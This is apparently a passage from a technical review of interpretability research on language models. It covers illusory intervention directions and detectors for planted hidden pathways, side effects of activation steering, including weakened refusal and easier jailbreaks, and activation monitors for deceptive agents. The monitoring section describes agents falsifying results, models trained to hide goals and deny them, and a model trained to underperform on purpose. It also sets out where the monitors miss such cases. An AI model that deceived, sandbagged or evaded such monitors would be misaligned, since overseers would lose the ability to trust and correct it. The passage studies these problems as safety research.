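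On the gender task, the distance to the nearest normal activation scored only 0.21–0.46. At the low end, an intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism was farther from normal activations than one that succeeded through the model's own mechanism in only 21% of comparisons. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to activate a helpful pathway, whereas changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Distrusting the closest activations instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the same measure scored 0.54–0.62 on the agreement task in Pythia-6.9B.

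Distance is also a poor way to tell harmless changes from harmful ones. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set the detectors to catch 90% of the interventions that relied on planted pathways. At that setting, three distance measures also flagged 93–100% of the patches that were unusual only in the null space.

An earlier algorithm from Grant and colleagues takes the abnormal part of a patched activation, adds it to normal runs, and measures how much the output changes. It wrongly flagged only 4% of the null-space patches. But in the language models, its AUROC on successful interventions ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 across models, tasks and pathway families.

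### Clamping later neurons to their normal range

Liu and Chen's own detector, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution, tests the layers after the intervention. It first records the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token on normal prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while clamping every later neuron to its range, so that any value outside the range moves to the nearest limit. The score is the margin that disappears, divided by the model's typical margin on normal prompts:

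(margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin

A negative result counts as zero. If clamping reduces the margin from 6 to 1 and the typical margin is 4, the score is 1.25.

The table compares this detector with nearest-neighbour distance. The last column is for a version that first moves each layer's activation towards the 30 most similar normal activations. This step might reveal an unusual combination of neurons even when each neuron is within its normal range. All figures are AUROCs for successful interventions.

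| Model and task | Distance, all families | Clamping, visible families | Clamping, in-range family | Clamping after projection, in-range family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
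| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores on visible pathways are less impressive than they look. A unit in the silent family has a normal range of zero, so clamping switches it off, which is nearly the same operation that produced the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test. Simple clamping did poorly on that test in the three larger models. Projecting first helped considerably in some cases, but no detector was reliable on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

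Some of the figures are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU with the same code and random seed, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853, and the clamping detector's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. A single result for one model and one direction therefore deserves little trust. Averages over many configurations should be steadier, and the advantage of clamping over distance on visible pathways held for every random seed in the larger models.

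Most of a detector's alarms can be wrong even when its AUROC is high. If only a few successes in a hundred depend on a hidden pathway, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 may flag more genuine successes than ones that depend on the pathway.

### Training a direction to avoid the shortcut

A detector can also be used during the search for a subspace. In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS training that grows as later MLP activations move away from those of normal prompts with the intended answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so interventions could work nearly as often through the model's own mechanism as through the shortcut.

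The penalty worked much less well when restricted DAS had no access to the main directions. It lowered the success rate from 66% to 17% for the hijack family but only from 34.5% to 30% for the distributed one. In the visible families, 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. A penalty can steer a search towards a genuine direction if one is available, but otherwise the search may still return a false one. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only at one site in GPT-2 small.

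Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS directions to match the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, and the resulting effects stayed close to that target. This prevents a direction from having a larger effect than the whole activation, but it can't guarantee that the direction uses the right mechanism, since the toy network's illusory direction already meets that target.

### How often the warning sign appears in unmodified models

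Unmodified models have no planted pathway to switch off, so Liu and Chen relied on the clamping score. They counted how many successful interventions scored above 1, which means that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical margin. They also added a third task, indirect object identification, for three of the models.

With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes showed the sign in every model and task. These interventions included whole-activation patches, DAS directions, and pushes along the difference between two class averages, at up to five times the size of that difference. The pushes most resemble steering, and at most 0.2% of their successes showed the sign. A small comparison found the sign in none of 591 successes in Qwen2.5-1.5B and in one of 599 in its instruction-tuned version.

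Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, when Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the one DAS had already found, the restricted search still succeeded on 24–33% of examples. None of its 2,232 successes showed the warning sign. Liu and Chen take this as evidence that the genuine signal spans more than a few directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued. A second direction that works is therefore not necessarily illusory.

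Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted successes showed the sign with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30% in each case. On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%, each out of about 70 successes. All these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20, where only 2 of 808 successes with ordinary DAS patches showed the sign.

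The unusual activity in these cases came from neurons that are often active but had left their normal range, not from normally silent units. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates for wrong-mechanism successes because they can't confirm the mechanism. Later layers sometimes compensate when an experimenter alters earlier ones, and this reaction to clamping could make a decision look more dependent on out-of-range activity than it was.

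### What the test can miss

To test how informative the low figures were, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The finding of 0.8% or less is therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom depend on single neurons leaving their normal range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

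The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that many learned effects run through attention. In six unmodified models with up to a billion parameters, they compared DAS with whole-activation patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of them, DAS moved the output in the intended direction even though copying the whole activation, alone or together with one other region, had no significant effect in that direction. When they held later attention patterns at their pre-patch values, the combined effect of DAS at these places fell by 75%.

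One example is a film review that contains "I cherished it". Patching the entire activation at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's judgement 9% as far as replacing the whole input did. Patching along a DAS direction at the same place moved it 86% as far. Holding later attention fixed removed nearly all of the difference, because the DAS patch had made the last word attend much more strongly to the verb.

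Most of the effects at the 4,300 places were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. This finding is compatible with Liu and Chen's low figures because Tanyel and Ayvaz counted places where a direction had any significant effect toward the intended result, while Liu and Chen counted changed answers that depended on out-of-range neurons. Still, an unused route seems easier to find in ordinary models than the 0.8% figure suggests, at least if a small effect is enough.

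### Consequences for the four uses

Steering is the least affected. Liu and Chen define a wrong mechanism relative to claims about how the model normally works, and they say that if the claim is only that a subspace can control behaviour, unnatural computation "may be acceptable". But a planted unit does nothing until its input crosses a threshold, so tests at moderate strength can't show the effect of stronger steering. A developer should test a steering vector at the strength they plan to use.

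Liu and Chen did not test weight edits, but their results suggest some precautions. ROME searches for an output vector that produces a new answer. This resembles a DAS search because both reward the answer regardless of the pathway that produces it. A penalty on abnormal activity in later layers might keep an edit closer to the model's ordinary pathway. The clamping detector, using ranges recorded before the edit, could help show whether an edited fact depends on out-of-range neurons. This check would also help in the experiment needed to separate the effect of an edit's pathway from the effect of its number of layers.

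The distance results show that a monitor looking for unusual activations at a single layer would often have ranked the interventions that worked through planted pathways as more normal than the genuine ones. Measuring how abnormal the later MLP layers looked worked better, with an AUROC of 0.57–0.94 for successes through visible pathways, though clamping usually did better still. Liu and Chen did not test whether a direction found through a planted pathway can be used to read the model's internal state, which is a different task from detecting abnormal computation.

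Auditing is affected most, because a successful patch is weak evidence that a model already had a goal. The planted pathways show that inferring a goal from a successful patch can fail almost every time, even on new prompts. A high clamping score would be a reason to doubt the evidence, but a low score wouldn't establish that the model normally uses the direction.

An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a pathway that some inputs do activate. Liu and Chen's pathways are inactive on a few thousand templated prompts, but other text might still activate them. A hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger would also be inactive on ordinary test prompts, and the clamping test would flag it in the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs, and not only interventions, can activate the unused routes they found. An auditor who finds such a pathway should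 therefore search for inputs that activate it before dismissing it as a product of the method.

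## Steering experiments: control without a faithful direction

If steering needs only a direction that works, developers can find one by gradient descent and ignore what it represents in the model. Representation finetuning, introduced in *ReFT* (2024), does roughly this. It takes the subspace patch that DAS uses to test how a model computes its answers and trains the patch to improve those answers instead.

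### From DAS to a training method

Take r directions, each of length one and all at right angles to one another, and stack them as the rows of a matrix R. Patching this subspace from a source activation s into an activation h gives

h + R^T(Rs − Rh)

The main version of representation finetuning, LoReFT, has no second input to copy from, so it computes the new values inside the subspace from h itself:

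h + R^T(Mh + c − Rh)

Gradient descent learns R, M and c from examples of the desired output, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If M equals R, the formula becomes h + R^Tc, which is steering with a fixed vector. If M and c are zero, it becomes directional ablation, which removes h's component in the subspace. LoReFT changes the residual stream at a few tokens near the start and end of the prompt.

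Llama-3 8B averaged 86.6% accuracy on eight sets of commonsense questions with LoReFT, and 80.8% with LoRA, which changes the weights instead and trains about 27 times as many parameters. LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic problems that require written reasoning, where LLaMA-7B scored 42.6% with LoReFT and 46.9% with LoRA. One suggested reason is that an intervention on the prompt has less influence on a long answer.

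None of these tests checks whether the model normally uses the subspace. The paper leaves open whether the method "creates new causal pathways or modifies the strength of some existing ones". Its results show that task performance can be enough to choose an intervention, but they don't show that illusory directions produced the gains. LoReFT works in the residual stream, where an illusory direction is less likely than inside an MLP layer.

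More recent comparisons are less favorable to methods of this kind. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model's answers express given concepts. Another language model scored how clearly the answers did so, from 0 to 2, and Yang and colleagues also measured fluency, general ability and safety. In both models, every activation method that made answers express the concept more strongly than a written prompt did also had larger side effects on average.

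The table gives some results for the smaller model. Relevance, also scored from 0 to 2, measures whether an answer still addresses the user's request. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
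|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Answers that have to bring in an unrelated concept will probably lose some relevance, but those produced with the written prompt also had to include the concept and lost much less. Among the activation methods, those trained on desired outputs generally had a better balance of effect and side effects than directions computed from activation statistics. It therefore seems reasonable to choose a direction by its results, as long as those results include side effects.

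### When steering has the opposite effect

Steering can work on average and still fail on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that a vector's effect varied widely from one input to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2024 study tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, and that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Part of the problem was that the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data was balanced.

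In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from several types of prompt. Every type worked on average, but 29–43% of samples shifted the wrong way, as did about half on the six datasets that were hardest to steer. Steering worked better when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions.

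A steering vector may be unreliable because it is a poor estimate of the feature's real direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that steering works better when the activations of positive and negative examples are easier to separate. In a synthetic experiment where they knew the true direction, the estimated direction was also closer to it when the separation was better. If this holds in real models, a faithful direction may make steering more reliable.

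Good separation can't prove that a direction is faithful, though, because the disconnected half of an illusory direction can separate examples well too.

Steering can also become less reliable when prompts change. Tan and colleagues found that vectors often generalised well, but for several concepts a reasonable change to the prompt made them fail. In Yang and colleagues' tests, changing the language usually had little effect on how strongly answers expressed the concept, but 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance in the new languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. Checking only whether a vector still produced the concept in Korean would have missed these losses.

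### Lost abilities

Steering can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered the model's score by 16 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Another method kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. The first method steers tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In this model, neutral text also falls on that side, so the method steered text that needed no correction.

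Yang and colleagues found that stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that two shifts of equal length can also do different amounts of damage, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They measured how far steering shifts activations towards directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks.

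*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. The rotation largely preserved benchmark accuracy at most angles, but accuracy fell on every benchmark in one range. The paper attributes this drop to a competing feature.

Tests of a model's ability are a poor substitute for tests of its safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering could make models easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests), even though their accuracy on two knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5%.

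### Spillover between behaviours

A vector intended for one behaviour may change others. In the ICML workshop paper *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied this in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment covers five categories of request that a model might refuse, such as copyright violations and scams.

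For each category, they gave the model matched prompts telling it either to comply or to follow safety policies strictly. They took the differences between the final-token activations and found the two directions along which these differences varied most. They then removed the plane spanned by these directions from the activations on new prompts and measured the change in the refusal margin, the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". A change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds of refusing by about 55.

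The table gives the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, over the last 12 layers of the three smaller models.

| Model | Same category | Other categories, average | Most affected other category | Random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

Removing a category's plane affected at least one other category as much as its own. The effect of one category's plane on another could also be much larger than the reverse. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for requests that violate platform policy lowered the refusal margin for harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the plane for harmful requests lowered the margin for policy-violating requests by only 0.21.

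Similar patterns appeared on jailbreak prompts and in tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for sexual content lowered the refusal margin by 3.7 to 4.2 in all eight jailbreak categories. In Mistral-7B, removing the plane for sycophancy about mathematics changed the margin by 7.0 for mathematics and 9.7 for geography.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the spillover to overlap between planes and to how closely a plane aligns with the directions that express the decision. The evidence is mixed. In the three smaller models, the rank correlation between overlap and effect size was only 0.16 to 0.46. In the main text, they link closer alignment with the decision directions to larger effects, but in an appendix on larger models they report the opposite for several.

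The experiment also shows less about separate behaviours than it seems to. Sharma and colleagues built every plane by contrasting compliance with refusal and didn't remove the shared decision signal before intervening, so removing any one plane would be expected to change refusal in every category. They didn't test whether removing a refusal plane changes sycophancy.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of spillover between behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each vector that reliably changed its target behaviour, they found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text didn't break down. A separate model then scored the steered answers from 1 to 4 on how strongly they showed each behaviour.

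Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects.

Side effects often depended on which behaviour Ong and colleagues steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between the two vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Measuring a vector's similarity to a refusal vector is a common safety check, but this similarity had no positive correlation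 with the measured effect on refusal.

### Keeping steered activations close to normal

If unnatural activations cause the harm, making them more natural should reduce it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* using a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. After adding a steering vector, they mixed the activation with an equal share of noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. This should produce a typical activation that keeps most of the intended change.

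Correcting steered activations with a diffusion model improved the balance between control and fluency in three settings: 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, vectors for three character traits, and vectors for positive sentiment. At the same level of fluency, the corrected activations expressed the intended concept more strongly, so the correction didn't simply weaken the steering. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation. Diffusion models trained with more computation worked better, which suggests that the improvement comes from making the activations more realistic.

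Luo and colleagues measured only fluency and the intended concept, so their results don't show whether correction preserves general ability or prevents spillover. Fluency also remained limited at high steering strength. In their examples of an "evil" persona, correction allowed a strength of 3 instead of 2 at the same fluency score of only 34 out of 100.

Other studies keep activations natural by following the curved region that normal activations occupy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this on questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?" Steering along the curve gave outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones than steering in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds a similar result when changing the average of a number distribution that a model predicts. Both tasks have a simple, known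 structure, which makes the curve easier to find than it would be for honesty or refusal.

Simpler corrections give less clear results. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports better fluency after limiting an activation's length and its projection onto the steering vector, but the method also penalises repeated words, which could explain some of the gain. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), letting activations grow slightly longer under strong steering reduced perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, by a factor of up to 1.8. Holding activations at exactly their normal length can therefore make the text worse.

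*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) presents evidence that later layers pull disturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent text. This could explain why text often stays fluent under moderate steering, though it can still show unwanted behaviour.

A normal-looking activation doesn't guarantee a normal mechanism either, as Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed.

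### Three explanations of a side effect

A side effect could come from a dormant pathway, a faithful direction that several behaviours share, or too strong an intervention. At least some tests would give different results depending on the cause.

| Test | Dormant pathway | Shared faithful direction | Too large a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the strength | Side effect shrinks, or vanishes below a threshold | Side effect and intended effect shrink together | Side effect shrinks faster than the intended effect |
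| Push equally far in random directions | Usually little effect | Usually little effect | Similar harm |
| Forecast from unsteered text | Fails | Often works | Fails |
| Clamp later neurons to their normal range | Side effect shrinks if single neurons were out of range | Side effect mostly remains | Side effect probably shrinks |

The spillover that Ong and colleagues measured probably doesn't come from steering strength alone. They kept the strength below the point where text broke down, and random directions had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that reducing the strength didn't make an intervention more selective. When they removed only a tenth of a plane from Llama-3-8B, the margin changed by 0.17 in the intended category and by 0.20 in the most affected other category. At full strength, the changes were 2.20 and 2.50.

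Sharma and colleagues' comparison with random planes is less convincing. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random plane contains on average only 2/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it hardly changes the activation. The planes they learned from the model probably contain much more. Ordinary steering experiments avoid this problem by comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same length.

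The forecasting results suggest that at least some side effects come from a shared faithful direction. Using only unsteered text, Ong and colleagues learned how activations at the steered layer relate to those a few layers later, and trained a detector for each behaviour. For the largest predicted side effects, they correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common outcome. A dormant direction hardly varies on unsteered text, so this method would have little chance of learning its effects.

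The forecasts leave most of the pattern unexplained, however. Their average rank correlations with the measured side effects were 0.27 to 0.39, while repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. Using the real change in activations instead of the predicted one helped only slightly, so much of the error seems to come from the detectors and therefore can't count as evidence for dormant pathways.

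Ong and colleagues also found that most side effects grew roughly in proportion to the steering strength. This is evidence against pathways that suddenly switch on partway through the tested range, like the ones Liu and Chen planted. It doesn't rule out a dormant direction like the one in the toy network, where the output changes in proportion to any push.

Restoring normal activations should help whether steering activated a dormant pathway or pushed too hard, so it is a poor way to distinguish the two. Both can also happen at once, because Liu and Chen found that an oversized push along a faithful direction can activate a dormant pathway. Luo and colleagues' results therefore suggest that unnatural activations cause some of the lost fluency, but don't show which mechanism is responsible.

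Clamping later neurons would test more directly for a dormant pathway. Liu and Chen used it only to check how a model reached the intended answer, and the studies of side effects described here didn't use it. Repeating Ong and colleagues' experiment with clamping would show which side effects disappear, although clamping misses some pathways.

### When steering counts as harmless

A faithful direction can steer well and still have side effects, because other behaviours may depend on it. These side effects may be easier to forecast than those of an unfaithful direction.

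A developer can reasonably call a steering vector harmless for a particular set of inputs and steering strength if tests under those conditions found no unacceptable side effects. The tests should use the languages and kinds of prompt that the model will encounter, and count how often steering has the opposite of the intended effect. They should also cover refusal and other safety behaviours, since these can get worse while scores on a knowledge test barely change. A written prompt is a useful comparison because it may achieve the same control with fewer side effects.

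Ong and colleagues' forecasts could help researchers decide which behaviours to test first, but the rest still need testing, because a side effect that runs through a dormant pathway might appear only once someone steers the model.

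## Monitoring experiments: whether a direction that steers also detects

In the toy network, steering depended on how strongly the output responded to a direction, while monitoring depended on how much activations varied along it. A direction can therefore be good for one use and poor for the other. Several studies have tested the same directions for both uses in real language models.

### Scoring the same directions twice

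*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding the direction of a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It covered 500 concepts at two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most methods learned a direction from 72 texts that expressed the concept and 72 that didn't.

To test detection, the researchers measured the activations of new texts along the direction. Some texts were harder to classify because they used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, the researchers added the direction to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply.

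The table gives averages over the four layers. A sparse autoencoder has separate detection and steering directions for each feature, but every other method used one direction for both.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe, trained to classify | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
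| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The detection and steering rankings hardly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.29. The three best detectors were statistically indistinguishable, and one of them, the linear probe, was next to last at steering. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by their detection score greatly improved detection but not steering. ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect and steer when it is trained for both, although a written prompt still steered better, with a score of 0.894. A later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders for steering.

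The vector trained only for steering was good at detecting concepts, so a direction found through its effect on the output can also be used for detection. But this vector steered worst in the test, so it is weak evidence that a direction that steers well will also detect well.

The detection task was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.914. A detector can therefore be accurate on this benchmark without using anything the model computes about the concept.

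### Between the best detector and the best steering direction

The best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the best direction for steering it, even when no illusory direction is involved. Suppose one number in an activation holds a feature plus noise, and a second number holds only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the feature exactly, so the best detector gives both numbers equal weight with opposite signs, although the second on its own contains no information about the feature. To steer, a developer would normally change only the first number.

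Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the two optima are. They tested directions of the form

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the class averages, Σ measures how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, much as ROME does when it multiplies a key by Σ⁻¹. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δ itself. Sadeghi and Becker compared the steering effects at a strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount, so no direction could win just by disturbing the model more.

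The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δ. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δ than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of Δ's steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well as Δ.

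Even Δ, the difference between class averages, doesn't always steer the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a concept can be present in the activations while Δ fails to change the output, because Δ isn't aligned with the directions the output depends on.

Chen and colleagues' persona vectors use Δ for both steering and monitoring. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the method starts from a written description of a character trait and takes the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the trait. A developer can project activations on this vector to monitor the trait, even before the model starts its answer, and can add or subtract the vector to strengthen or suppress the trait. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test character traits, but their results suggest that this vector is better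 suited to steering and that a noise-corrected version might be a better monitor.

A developer can also use one direction to detect and another to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on trivia questions, using a detector to pick out questions that the model would probably get wrong and steering only those towards "I don't know". For the same loss of correct answers, this raised the share of uncertain errors on which the model abstained by 17 to 29 percentage points, compared with 12 to 25 when they steered every question. However, the selective method met their preset criteria in only one of the three models.

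### Accurate detectors that point along idle directions

A detector can be accurate even though pushing along its direction does nothing. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how ordinary regression produces such detectors. If we describe activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, the detector's weight on each one is

covariance with the feature / (variance + λ/n)

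where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which ordinary regression sets to zero. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 0.0001 along another, and their covariances with the feature are 10 and 0.001. Ordinary regression gives the first direction a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 10, so the detector points almost exactly along the quiet direction. With λ/n = 1, the weights are about 0.1 and 0.001, and the detector points along the loud one.

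Testing on new data reveals such a detector in some cases but not in others, and Emneby and colleagues found one of each. In a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states, the ordinary detector had less than a tenth of the penalised detector's error on new sequences. Yet pushing along the ordinary detector's directions had virtually no effect on the output, and they were almost perpendicular to the ones that DAS found. In Llama-2-7B, where the detectors estimated people's birth years, pushing along the ordinary detector's directions had just as little effect, but its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people. The penalised detector's error stayed at about 0.28.

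But a detector can point along an idle direction and still get its reading from activity that isn't idle. Each direction contributes its weight times the amount by which activations vary along it. In the example with variances of 100 and 0.0001, the standard deviations are 10 and 0.01. With a weight of 0.1, the loud direction typically contributes 1 to the reading, while the quiet direction, with a weight of 10, contributes 0.1. Nearly all of the reading comes from the loud direction, even though the detector points mostly along the quiet one. Pushing activations along a detector's weights therefore tests whether that direction can steer, but doesn't show which activity the detector reads.

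*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports this distinction. It found that the sparse autoencoder features most aligned with a truth detector's weights differed from those that drove the model's answers. Accounting for each feature's activity identified many more of the features that affected behaviour.

The illusory direction in GPT-2 small is a more worrying case. Most of its reading probably comes from idle activity, since Makelov and colleagues found the clearer signal in its null-space part. A monitor along this direction would work on familiar sentences. It would probably detect the loss of the position signal before layer 8, because the MLP layer computes its hidden activations from the residual stream that carries the signal. But if further training led later heads to get the position from elsewhere, the reading could stay the same while the model's behaviour changed.

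### Monitors for deception

A monitor can detect a behavior from activations that don't cause it, as long as the two remain correlated. In an extreme example, *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained detectors on GLM's activations. These activations can't have influenced what the agents did, yet a linear detector for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979.

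Despite that score, the detector missed many transcripts with falsification at low false-positive rates. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of these transcripts, but with one that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results with more training data in *Telling FIBS*. They trained monitors on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. They then tested the monitors on AI agents doing simulated office and programming work, some of which had been told to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the monitor's readings for the answers "Yes" and "No".

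The best monitors had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks. The strongest text monitors, language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one activation monitor on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

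The best monitors combined information across layers and tokens, so they don't correspond to a single direction. The simplest design averaged six linear detectors, one per layer. On the larger models, its AUROC was within 0.05 of the other designs', except on Kimi K3, where it scored 0.89 and the two most complex designs scored 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same steps they used for testing, so the rate could be higher in deployment. Even a true rate of 1% can be too high when sabotage is rare. If one step in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of such steps, it raises about 110 false alarms for each harmful step it catches. The researchers also say false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

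Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the monitors on lies that a reader couldn't detect from the transcript alone. They used eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, and compared these false denials with honest denials of goals the models didn't have. AUROCs were above 0.90 for five models and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. The eighth, trained to underperform in mathematics, scored 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers suspect that without the example, the model doesn't believe it has the goal. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) raises the same general problem, that models in such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

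### When the correlation breaks

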